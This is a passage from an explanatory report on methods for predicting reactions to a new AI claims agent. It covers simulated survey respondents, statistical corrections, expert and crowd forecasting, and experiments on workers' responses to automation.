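| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The correlation for averages is good compared with the roughly 0.2 achieved by two simpler statistical methods using the 2025 answers. It is also uncertain because there were only 22 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.90. Ten of the questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so the model might have seen their results. Without those ten, the correlation rose to 0.80, which is further evidence against memory as the explanation.

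The failure on ideology is less serious than it looks. Conservatives and liberals in Baltimore gave similar answers to questions about local shops and open windows, so even the order in the real data was mostly noise. The failure on variance is more serious because the two halves of the real sample agreed almost perfectly on variance. Fine-tuning the model on an earlier year's survey raised the correlation for variance only to 0.44.

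The twins' rankings were good, but the percentages giving some answers were far off, as can also happen with written scenarios. For example, 85% of the twins said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real residents, and 75% said they wanted to stay in their current home, compared with 30%. The distribution of the twins' answers differed detectably from the residents' on 20 of the 22 questions.

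### Too much agreement

The most common complaint about simulated respondents is that they agree with one another too much, like the twins who all walked a few times a week. In the Baltimore test, the variance of their answers was on average about 60% of the variance of human answers. This matters to the insurer because a simulation that gets the average reaction right may still include none of the few customers who shout, sue or go to the newspapers, and those customers could cause most of the insurer's trouble.

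Simulated people in the same group can be too alike, while the groups differ too much from each other. Chen and colleagues found that political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. When they used simulated answers to decide which group to target, the gaps between groups were two to four times too large, and the answers led them to the wrong group at least half the time.

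The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that these surveys exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

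The Baltimore twins, by contrast, predicted differences between Black and White residents fairly well. The two results come from different measures. Bafna and colleagues tested whether the twins could predict which questions the groups would differ on and in which direction. The twins were much worse at predicting how large the differences would be. If the insurer's simulation suggests that older customers will resist the agent more than younger ones, that is worth checking with real customers, but the simulated size of the gap is not yet reliable enough to plan around.

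Simulated respondents also seem to do better on familiar subjects. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight describes trying to build the strongest simulated poll it could. The poll reproduced the broad structure of partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions, but failed on almost everything else. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to publish bad news about simulated ones, though its finding agrees with Pew's.

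### The 2026 midterms

Elections are about the easiest test of simulated respondents, because models are trained on a great deal of text about how different kinds of people vote. Unlike opinion surveys, elections also produce a real result to check forecasts against. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) reports a test on 14 Senate races. The firm created 1,000 profiles for each state, using the 2024 results and national figures on party identification to set the mix. It then asked a version of GPT-6 how each simulated person was likely to vote, and froze the forecasts five weeks before election day.

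| | Simulated voters | Average of real polls on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight's headline that simulated voters did not beat real surveys is true, but they came closer than it suggests. A difference of one correctly called winner in 14 races could easily be luck, and the vote count was still preliminary. The pattern of errors is more useful than the score. The simulation was worst for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose past gives the fewest clues to their choices. Every customer's past will likewise give few clues to how they will react to the claims agent.

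An academic test had the opposite problem. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, gave simulated voters biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news, then asked how they would vote for the House of Representatives. The Democrats led by 18.7 points in the simulation and by 8.7 in the polling average. Because the comparison is with polls rather than the election result, some of the 10-point gap may be polling error. But the Senate polls in Verasight's test were off by only 3.8 points on average, and a House polling error of that size would leave most of the gap unexplained.

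So one simulation leaned further towards the Republicans than the polls did, and the other much further towards the Democrats. Simulations don't always exaggerate stereotypes, either. Verasight's simulated voters got the direction of most demographic differences right but made them too small, whereas Pew had found them too large, as had Chen and colleagues. The methods differed in many ways, including whether the model gave probabilities or single answers, and nobody has isolated the reason for the conflicting results. An insurer therefore has to measure its own simulation's bias against real people's answers to its own question, because there is no standard amount of bias to subtract.

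### Adding some real answers

Statisticians have a way to do this with fewer real people than an ordinary survey would need. The researcher simulates a large number of customers and puts the same question to a small number of real ones. She also simulates each of the real ones. This overlap shows her how far the simulation is off, and she adds the average gap to the simulated result:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - s_i\right)$$

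The first term is the average answer of the $N$ simulated customers, where 1 means an appeal and 0 means no appeal. In the second term, $y_i$ is the answer of the $i$-th of the $n$ real customers in the overlap, and $s_i$ is the answer of her simulated counterpart.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 52% of 10,000 simulated customers would appeal against the agent. The researcher also questions 400 real customers, of whom 38% would appeal, while 50% of their simulated counterparts would. The simulation is 12 points too high for these 400, so the corrected estimate is 52 − 12 = 40%. This correction works even if the model is inaccurate or biased, provided that the 400 people are a random sample of the customers the insurer cares about and the model has not learned from their answers.

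The method saves money only if the model accurately predicts how individuals' answers differ. The 400 real answers alone would give a margin of error of about 4.8 points. If each simulated customer matches her real counterpart 85% of the time, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 3.7 points. If they match only 70% of the time, the margin is about 5.3 points, and the insurer would get a more precise estimate from the real answers alone. Hullman and colleagues describe a version that gives weak simulations less weight, so that with proper tuning the result is at least as precise as the human answers alone.

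So far the savings have been small. In one case Hullman and colleagues report, adding 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones produced a dataset worth at most 11,275 human decisions. Another team, working with 100 human answers to large social surveys, gained up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to measure the bias would be just as happy using those answers alone. For a cheap online survey, she probably would.

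Researchers can correct treatment effects too. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derive estimators for randomised experiments in which only some participants give real answers but the model makes a prediction for everyone. These estimators stay unbiased even when the model is wrong, which matters because its errors may differ between the two groups. If the model is accurate about the human handler but overstates appeals against the AI agent by five points, an uncorrected estimate of the treatment effect will be off by five points. This can happen even when the model is right about most individuals.

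None of this helps with the gap between now and the future. Let $S$ be the simulated appeal rate, $H$ the rate that today's customers report, and $F$ the real rate once the agent exists. The total error of the simulation is then

$$F - S = (H - S) + (F - H)$$

The correction estimates the first bracket, which was −12 points in the example. The second bracket covers every difference between today's answers and future behaviour, including those caused by hypothetical bias, an agent unlike the one in the story, and changes in society. The 400 real customers' answers can't be used to estimate it because they were also given today. Suppose customers later have AI agents that file appeals for them, and the real rate is 60%. The corrected estimate of 40% would then be 20 points too low, yet the insurer might trust it because its margin of error is 3.7 points. Asking more people would shrink the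 margin of error but wouldn't reduce the 20-point gap.

### Asking simulated people about future AI

The closest test to the insurer's problem concerns attitudes to the AI of 2024. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) gave four models the profiles of real respondents to a European Union survey about AI and work. Several models ranked age and education groups largely correctly on broad attitudes to AI, but some samples that ranked the groups correctly were still far off on the levels. Attitudes to specific uses of AI at work were particularly hard to reproduce, and the insurer's claims agent is such a use. The survey was also about two years old by then, so some of its results may have been in the models' training data, which won't be the case for the claims agent.

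If nobody has used a system, there are no recorded reactions to it for a model to learn from. Researchers have tested a mild form of this problem. The Baltimore twins handled new questions fairly well, and GPT-4 handled unpublished experiments, but most of these questions and experiments concerned things people already knew. The Baltimore errors were largest where the answer depended on particular circumstances, such as the respondent's own street or the local housing market. It is still a conjecture that models will do worse on technologies nobody has used. A model might combine what it has learned about refused claims, call centres and self-service checkouts, much as a human participant would.

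Researchers could test that conjecture on past technologies. They would ask a model whose training text ends before a technology became common to predict reactions that are now on record. The developer would have to document the training text properly, because a single later article about the technology could reveal those reactions. The makers of the largest commercial models generally don't provide such documentation.

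Simulated respondents also tend to know too much. The Baltimore simulation predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about Homeland, a neighbourhood in the city, but 56% of real residents said they knew nothing about it. Pew found a similar problem on factual questions. Neither study asked about AI agents, but the same error seems likely with questions about them. For example, a real policyholder may notice only that a letter has no name at the bottom, while a simulated one may understand what an agent is, how it can fail and where to complain.

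Training text also contains many stories about rebellious or heartless machines. These may make simulated customers too suspicious of the agent, but none of the studies above tested this. Real customers know such stories too, so fiction would cause an error only if it influenced the model more than it influences them, or in a different direction. The insurer could check by describing the same decision as the work of "an AI agent" in one version and "a new computer system" in another. If the wording changes simulated customers' reactions much more than real customers' reactions, fiction would be one possible cause.

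Finally, the companies that train the models have an interest in how people see AI. The four models in the European study came from different companies and performed differently, so the choice of model matters. Models can also be too positive in general. The online list of studies mentions simulated consumers who liked products more than real consumers did, and four of the models in the noodle experiment never turned down a purchase. Simulated customers this agreeable would rarely appeal against a refusal. It is an open question whether models favor AI more than other products, and comparing models from several companies may not answer it, because all of those companies sell AI.

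## How well can experts and crowds predict other people's reactions?

The insurer could also ask its claims managers to predict how customers will react, rather than asking real or simulated customers about themselves. The managers have watched thousands of people argue over refusals, and they may know better than any one customer how often a threat to appeal turns into an appeal. Such predictions can be about either the result of a planned study or a future event.

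### Scoring a forecast

If a manager says that 38% of refused customers will appeal, her error is simply the distance between 38% and the real figure. Probabilities are harder to score, because someone who gives an event a 70% chance isn't shown to be wrong when it fails to happen. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_i - o_i\right)^2$$

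Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a manager gives a 70% chance that more than a third of refused customers will appeal in the agent's first year. If that happens, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it doesn't, she scores 0.49, where lower is better. Exaggerating would worsen her expected score. If she believes 70%, she can expect an average of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by saying 100%.

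Experts can do worse than 0.25, the Brier score for answering 50% every time. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* covers experts' forecasts about five attempts to repeat published laboratory experiments. None of the attempts succeeded. The experts' mean score was 0.40. On whether the repeat would find a statistically significant effect, it was 0.55, the same as answering 74% every time. Answering 0% every time would have scored a perfect 0, so with so few studies and the same outcome in each, the score mostly measures the experts' optimism.

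### Questions that begin with "if"

Questions about reactions to a future technology are usually conditional, such as "If an agent can do a claims handler's whole job by 2030, what share of customers will appeal against its refusals?" If no such agent exists by 2030, nobody can check which forecasts were right. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, then have to refund the bets. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives this as one reason why these markets have been slow to offer conditional questions.

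Forecasts are even harder to check when the decision-maker wants to compare two conditions, as is often the case. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted the cybercrime losses that Americans would report to the FBI in 2031. Their median was $70 billion if AI progresses rapidly and $46 billion if it progresses slowly. At most one of these forecasts can ever be checked against a real figure, so nobody can check the $24 billion difference, which is the part a policymaker would care about.

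Even an accurate conditional forecast may not measure the effect of the condition. In Alexander's example, a party may win an election because the economy is already bad, so "if they win, the economy will be bad" can be true even if their winning does no harm. Suppose the public in 2030 is equally likely to be friendly or hostile to AI, and the chance of a backlash against the claims agent is 10% if the public is friendly and 50% if it is hostile (invented numbers). If the insurer would launch the agent only in a friendly climate, the correct forecast of a backlash if it launches is 10%. If the board took this as permission to launch in any climate, the risk would be 30%.

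Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is trying to measure how well AI forecasters handle such questions by having them forecast a strategy computer game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, which they can't do with an insurance market.

### Guessing the results of experiments

Experiments are a cleaner test because the condition is always met and the results arrive within months. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a dull online task, pressing two keys in turn, under 15 different incentives. The average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Senior and much-cited academics did no better than the rest. Non-experts made larger errors but ranked the incentives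 about as well as the experts did. DellaVigna later helped found the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post a study's design and collect forecasts before the results are known.

Averaging works because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, but it can't remove an error that everybody shares. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) uses an experiment with "lost" wallets as an example. The experimenters varied the money in each wallet and counted how many people returned it, and economists predicted the results. The paper also collects 104 papers with forecasts from more than 41,000 people.

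| Money in the wallet | Economists' prediction | Wallets returned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists exactly predicted the return rate for the fullest wallets, which held $94, but missed the main finding, that people were more likely to return wallets with more money. They expected the money to make people slightly less honest and lower the return rate by three percentage points, whereas it raised the rate by 27 points. If the experimenters had used only the $94 wallets, the forecast would have looked very accurate.

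An insurer would mostly want forecasts to help it choose between designs, such as two refusal letters. Evans and colleagues tested this use on pairs of policies from past studies. Some ways of combining forecasts did better than random guessing, which is a minimal standard, but others did not.

Researchers have also bet on whether published findings will hold up. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, repeated 28 classic experiments on social behaviour and decision-making. Sixteen (57%) succeeded, while prediction market prices had implied 70% and forecasters surveyed had expected 65%. The markets' error amounts to about four experiments, so it could be due to chance, though the cancer researchers had also overestimated how many would succeed.

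It matters more whether forecasters could tell which findings would replicate. The correlation between market prices and outcomes was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. For the survey it was 0.26, which could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues found higher correlations in their larger collection, 0.54 for markets and 0.47 for surveys. So forecasters can partly predict which findings will replicate, but Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that rerunning the experiment is much more informative than asking them.

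Expertise helps with some experiments. In *Can large language models help predict results*, researchers' forecasts of a complicated behavioural study had an average correlation of 0.61 with the real effects, compared with 0.38 for people recruited at the University of Auckland. Individual Auckland forecasts had a median squared error of 0.28, against 0.09 for the researchers, but pooling the first forecasts of one Auckland group reduced the error to 0.13. A company without experts can therefore make up some of the difference by asking more people. It can also ask a language model, since *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) finds that language models now forecast experiments well too.

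### A year of social change

The public's reaction to the claims agent will unfold over years, while the rest of society also changes. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports the closest test of forecasts under those conditions. In May 2020, 86 teams of social scientists received 39 months of data on 12 measures of American life, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. Each team chose which measures to forecast and predicted their monthly values for a year.

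The study compared the scientists' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public who saw the same data, and with three simple statistical methods. One method used the historical average and another extended a straight line. The third, a random walk, started from the latest figure and added changes similar to past ones. The scientists were more accurate than the public on four of the 12 measures, and more accurate than all three statistical methods on one.

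The scientists did better in a second tournament six months later, with 120 teams and fresher data. They beat all three methods on five measures but did worse than the straight-line forecast on polarisation. Only one of the top teams from the first tournament was among the winners of the second, so much of the earlier success was probably luck. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the team had expertise in the subject, came from several disciplines, used a simple model and relied on past data.

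The scientists had a hard task because they were forecasting the first year of a pandemic. Anyone forecasting reactions to a powerful new AI faces much the same difficulty, since a huge change is under way and the data contain nothing quite like it. Reactions to the claims agent are even harder to forecast because there are no past appeals against its decisions to extrapolate from. The closest substitute is the record of appeals against human handlers.

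A theory might fill that gap. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* tests the idea that opinion drifts towards the side with the advantage in moral arguments. Its forecasts of 60 opinions in a 2021 national survey had a typical error of about 5.4 percentage points, against 5.7 for a simple benchmark. Extending past trends did just as well as the theory. The gain over the benchmark is small, but the theory doesn't need years of polls, as trends do, because people can judge the arguments about a new issue straight away.

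Betting markets appear to do better. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million settled contracts and found their prices well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70% happened about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that prices in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low. Even a well-calibrated forecast can be useless. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. People also bet mostly on questions that someone can settle, which leaves out much of what the insurer wants to know.

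### What has been settled about AI

Very few forecasts of how people will react to AI can yet be checked against what happened. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Those questions are about weapons, energy technology and what AI can do, not how the public responds to AI.

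Those results still matter here because any forecast of a reaction includes a guess about what people will be reacting to. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, individuals in either group did no better than an algorithm that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but did not beat extending the trend. Forecasters don't always underestimate AI, at least over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was close on four of five tests of AI ability.

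The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and some of its questions are about adoption. One, whose wording appears on *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, asks what percentage of US work hours a Federal Reserve or similar study will estimate to be assisted by generative AI. The experts predicted 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the 2025 figure at 5.7%, about 40% higher than the experts predicted, even though they made their forecast during 2025.

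Revenue is another rough measure of adoption, since it reflects what people and companies will pay for. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd was also on the panel, and his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies was too high, though he says the outcome may still fall inside his range.

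These misses don't show that forecasters misjudge people. Revenue may have grown faster than they expected because the technology improved faster, while customers may have responded to each improvement predictably. To separate errors about technology from errors about people, a panel would have to ask how much people will pay for an AI of a stated ability, which has all the problems of a conditional question. Revenue is also a poor measure of acceptance. An insurer that replaces its claims handlers with an AI agent adds to an AI company's revenue even if every policyholder hates the change. Most forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or output by now, and Todd counts that as correct.

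Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On June 12, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Forecasting Research Institute correctly ruled that this did not count under the question's rules, because the models were already public. But a company that wanted to know whether governments would start restricting AI had its answer within two days of the survey's close, and the forecasters who had put the odds high got no credit.

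### What will the public think of conscious machines?

The most detailed forecasts of public reaction are about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience, which may never exist. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a long survey of 67 people, conducted in February and March 2025. Eighteen of them studied digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, seven were professional forecasters, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and four claimed no particular expertise.

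For the questions about the public, respondents had to assume that someone creates the first digital mind by 2040, using machine learning, and then picture the world ten years later. About 50 people answered each question.

| Ten years after the first digital mind | Median forecast | Spread of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens who believe that digital minds exist | 60% | 27.5 points |
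| Citizens who want them to have basic protection from harm | 50% | 33.5 points |
| Citizens who want them to have civil rights as well, such as owning themselves | 30% | 25 points |
| Chance that their rights are among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% | 58.8 points |

In the last row, the experts come close to saying they don't know. On the others, they roughly agree that the public will divide, with more people believing that machines have feelings than supporting protections for them, and more supporting protections than rights. They expect people to grow attached to machines that talk about their feelings, but also to have an economic interest in not believing them. Several experts pointed to farm animals, whose suffering many people deplore but continue to pay for.

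Present opinion is far below 60% in the two polls that Caviola and Saad cite. Ladak and Caviola found that about 25% of people thought AI could someday have real feelings, 44% thought it impossible and the rest were unsure. Anthis and colleagues found that 38% thought AI sentience possible and 24% thought it impossible. For the forecast to come true, the share of people who believe such minds exist would have to be well above the share who now think they are possible.

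The forecast isn't absurd, because it describes people who have lived alongside these systems for ten years. But when Ladak and Caviola also asked people to imagine a future in which all the relevant experts were certain that some very humanlike AIs had experiences, most still doubted that the machines would experience much. So respondents expected to remain doubtful, while experts expected the public to be persuaded. The two questions differ, since someone can believe that a machine feels a little without believing that it feels a lot. My own guess would be no more reliable than theirs, and neither method has a track record on questions like this one.

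The sample may also have biased the results, though the answers give little sign of it. Most participants had some connection to communities that take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism and AI safety, and people who believe in something may expect others to come to believe it too. But those who studied digital minds had the lowest median estimate for public belief, 55%, while the philosophers and other academics had the highest, 66%. The groups are small, so this is only weak evidence.

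Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and perhaps nobody ever will. The earliest can be checked only ten years after an event whose date is unknown. There is also no accepted test for subjective experience, so people could disagree for decades about whether the ten years had begun. The wording of the final poll would also affect the result, as the gap between 25% and 38% in today's polls suggests.

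One part of the survey was scored immediately. Participants predicted their own expert group's median answer on public belief, and every group guessed too low, by 3.6 to 8.4 points, though the differences could be due to chance. This shows that participants knew their colleagues fairly well, which is a different skill from knowing the public.

Caviola and Saad suggest adding short-term questions, such as whether the rights of digital minds will become a live political issue within two years. Forecasters could also predict next year's result in an existing poll with the same wording. Such questions would identify people who forecast opinion badly, but they may not show whose forecasts for 2050 to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks.

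### When to ask about other people

People misjudge their own future behaviour but can be more realistic about other people's. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students about a coming charity sale of daffodils. While 83% said they would buy one, the students predicted that only 56% of their fellow students would. In the end, 43% did. The insurer could copy this by adding a question to its survey: "Out of 100 customers in this position, how many would appeal?" The question should be most useful where an honest answer about oneself is embarrassing, as with padding a claim.

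A low opinion of other people helped the students predict accurately, but it probably also misled the economists about the wallets. When forecasters all share a theory of how people behave, a small experiment on real people is more informative than a large panel of forecasters. The insurer should be most suspicious when all its managers agree about something none of them has seen.

Some reactions come from institutions rather than individuals. A policyholder can say whether she would appeal, but she can't learn by introspection whether a regulator will ban automated refusals or a rival insurer will advertise human handlers. Forecasters have a short record on such questions, but they are the natural people to ask because they can at least study how regulators and rivals have behaved before.

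The insurer can test its own forecasters before relying on them. It could ask its managers to predict next quarter's appeals against human refusals, then check whether their median prediction is more accurate than last quarter's figure. If it isn't, the insurer has little reason to rely on their predictions about the agent.

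## How are the responses of workers and institutions tested?

A customer who dislikes the claims agent can appeal or change insurer without anyone else's agreement, but a claims handler who dislikes it has a salary to lose, a supervisor to please and perhaps a union that bargains for the whole office. He may use the agent every day only because his employer set his targets on the assumption that he would, much as some people kept renaming files for the robot boss. An institution's response depends even less on any one person's private opinion. A regulator can act only under existing laws, a rival insurer has to consider what its competitors are doing, and in both cases several people with different views must settle on one decision.

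Researchers mostly survey workers, managers and officials individually. To study how institutions decide, they also have groups of people act out the decision in a game.

### Warning people about their jobs

In the survey behind *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. To test whether such worries turn into political demands, researchers give information about automation to a random subset of participants, then ask all participants for their views on taxes, retraining and regulation.

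The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three of these experiments and found little effect. The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) reports that raising people's awareness of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. It also did not reduce their opposition to globalisation, which might have fallen if people had been blaming foreign trade for jobs that machines took.

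UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which Zhang and Anil Menon tested whether people respond more strongly when the threat seems closer. In March 2024, they divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no date. Support for retraining or a basic income hardly changed. Only the group given the most distant date, 2060, worried significantly more about losing their jobs. The researchers suggest that this group found its date more believable. If so, the experiment provides little evidence of how people react once they believe that such AI is about to arrive, because those who read "2026" may never have believed it.

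Other researchers have had more success with information about people's own occupations. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) asked about 4,300 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Some participants then saw an average estimate for their own occupation. It came from other workers' guesses in an earlier survey, although the researchers told some participants that it came from a study by expert economists at Oxford. Those who saw a higher figure than they expected wanted higher taxes and a larger basic income, and said they were more likely to join a union, but they were no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. Workers who saw a figure at least 50 percentage points above their own guess wanted income tax to be about four points higher and a basic income about twice as large.

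This experiment also suggests how a real effect can disappear from an average. Suppose one claims handler thinks he has a 20% chance of losing his job, another thinks she has an 80% chance, and both then read that the figure is 60% (invented numbers). He may want more protection than before and she may want less, so their average demand stays the same. Golin and Rauh avoided this problem by relating each person's answers to the gap between the figure and that person's earlier guess. This cancelling can't fully explain Zhang's result, though, because people reacted much more to bad news than to good news. Personal relevance can't fully explain it either, because Zhang had also told people about their chances of losing their jobs. Golin and Rauh call her evidence on policy demands inconclusive, which seems fair.

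Watching or using AI may affect people differently from reading about it. Anelli and colleagues showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. This changed their support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI themselves. Those people felt no more at risk and liked the technology more, yet they supported progressive social policy more strongly. The two studies differ on which policies people come to want. The British result also shows that measuring only fear could miss a political reaction.

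### Signing a petition

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by an invented politician. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this figure by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But when people chose particular policies, all three statements slightly raised support for redistribution and education, so raising the subject may be enough to make people want more of both.

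About two months later, a follow-up with 2,991 people found no remaining effect. It was less able to detect small effects, and Donald Trump's election win and the fall of the German government in the meantime may have affected people's answers. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that reactions to a few paragraphs can predict how workers will vote after a year of headlines about layoffs. Zhang's null result has held up for predicted dates of arrival, but not for bad news about people's own occupations or for political arguments, at least while people still have them in mind.

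Battiston and colleagues also compared what participants said they would do with what they did. Almost 43% said they would sign one of three online petitions on the subject, but about 3% of all participants signed one. Part of this gap probably arose because the polling company did not allow a link beside the question, so people had to follow one at the end of the survey.

The people who signed also had different views from those who had said they would. In the group that read no statement, 17% said they would sign the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. If people had signed as they said they would, the optimistic petition would have received about a quarter of the signatures, but it received 12%, and the balanced one received 52%. The researchers couldn't link signatures to the statement each person had read, so the experiment does not show whether any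 statement changed what people did. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a later experiment scheduled for June 2026, measures behaviour more simply, by recording whether participants opt in to training.

### Which tasks would workers give away?

An agent could take over some of a handler's tasks and leave the rest, which questions about losing a whole job don't capture. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about particular tasks. Participants first talked aloud about their work, and considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether automating it might threaten their job. Then they rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

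The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6% averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. The 46.1% would be higher with a lower cutoff, since someone who answers 2 still wants the AI to do the task "slightly". The ratings of single tasks are also rough, because tasks received, on average, about eight ratings each at most.

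The question leaves out what the employer does with the time saved. A claims handler may gladly give up writing settlement letters if she can spend longer on difficult claims, but not if the insurer then halves the team. Asking her to think about job security first helps, but she still has to guess what the insurer will do. Shao and colleagues also asked how much collaboration each task would need. In 45.2% of occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with the AI, which an agent that does the whole job would not provide.

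Shao and colleagues compared these wishes with records of people using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. Shao and colleagues concluded that usage records may miss what workers want, but the comparison is weak evidence for this because the records don't reliably show people's occupations.

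Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that software that classifies chats tends to assign them to generic tasks, because it has the text but usually not the user's job. For example, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. The category can include both a lawyer editing a contract and a nurse editing a report.

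Bick and colleagues ran four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, each of about 5,000 American adults. Workers saw the ten most important tasks of their occupation, marked the ones they did, and then marked those for which they regularly used generative AI. More than 20% of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. AI use was below 70% for every task. People doing nearly the same work therefore differed a great deal in whether they used AI.

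Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than predicted from its abilities. Bick and colleagues suggest that limited technical skills, data privacy and compliance rules may hold them back. Claims handlers work with private data under many rules, so their current use of AI may reflect what their employer permits more than what they want.

Both studies use the US government's list of occupational tasks, so researchers could compare workers' wishes with their actual use of AI, task by task. Where workers want AI but don't use it, something may be stopping them, and where they use it without wanting it, their employer may be pushing them. The comparison would be imperfect, because the wishes are about a machine that does a task completely, while the tools in use mostly help with it.

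### Strikes and silence

A survey of individual workers can't show whether they will strike. *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation* contrasts Rotterdam's dockworkers, who went on strike to slow or prevent automation, with the Las Vegas resort workers' union, which was more accommodating. It argues that the range of occupations in a union strongly affects how it responds. If that is right, the insurer should ask whether its handlers have their own union or share one with programmers and sales staff, because that could matter more than their average opinion of the agent.

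Workers can also resist a technology secretly. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, cite a study of football factories in Pakistan, where workers misinformed the owners about a technology that would have saved money, and few owners adopted it. Workers who plan to mislead their employer have little reason to say so in a survey, especially one the employer is paying for.

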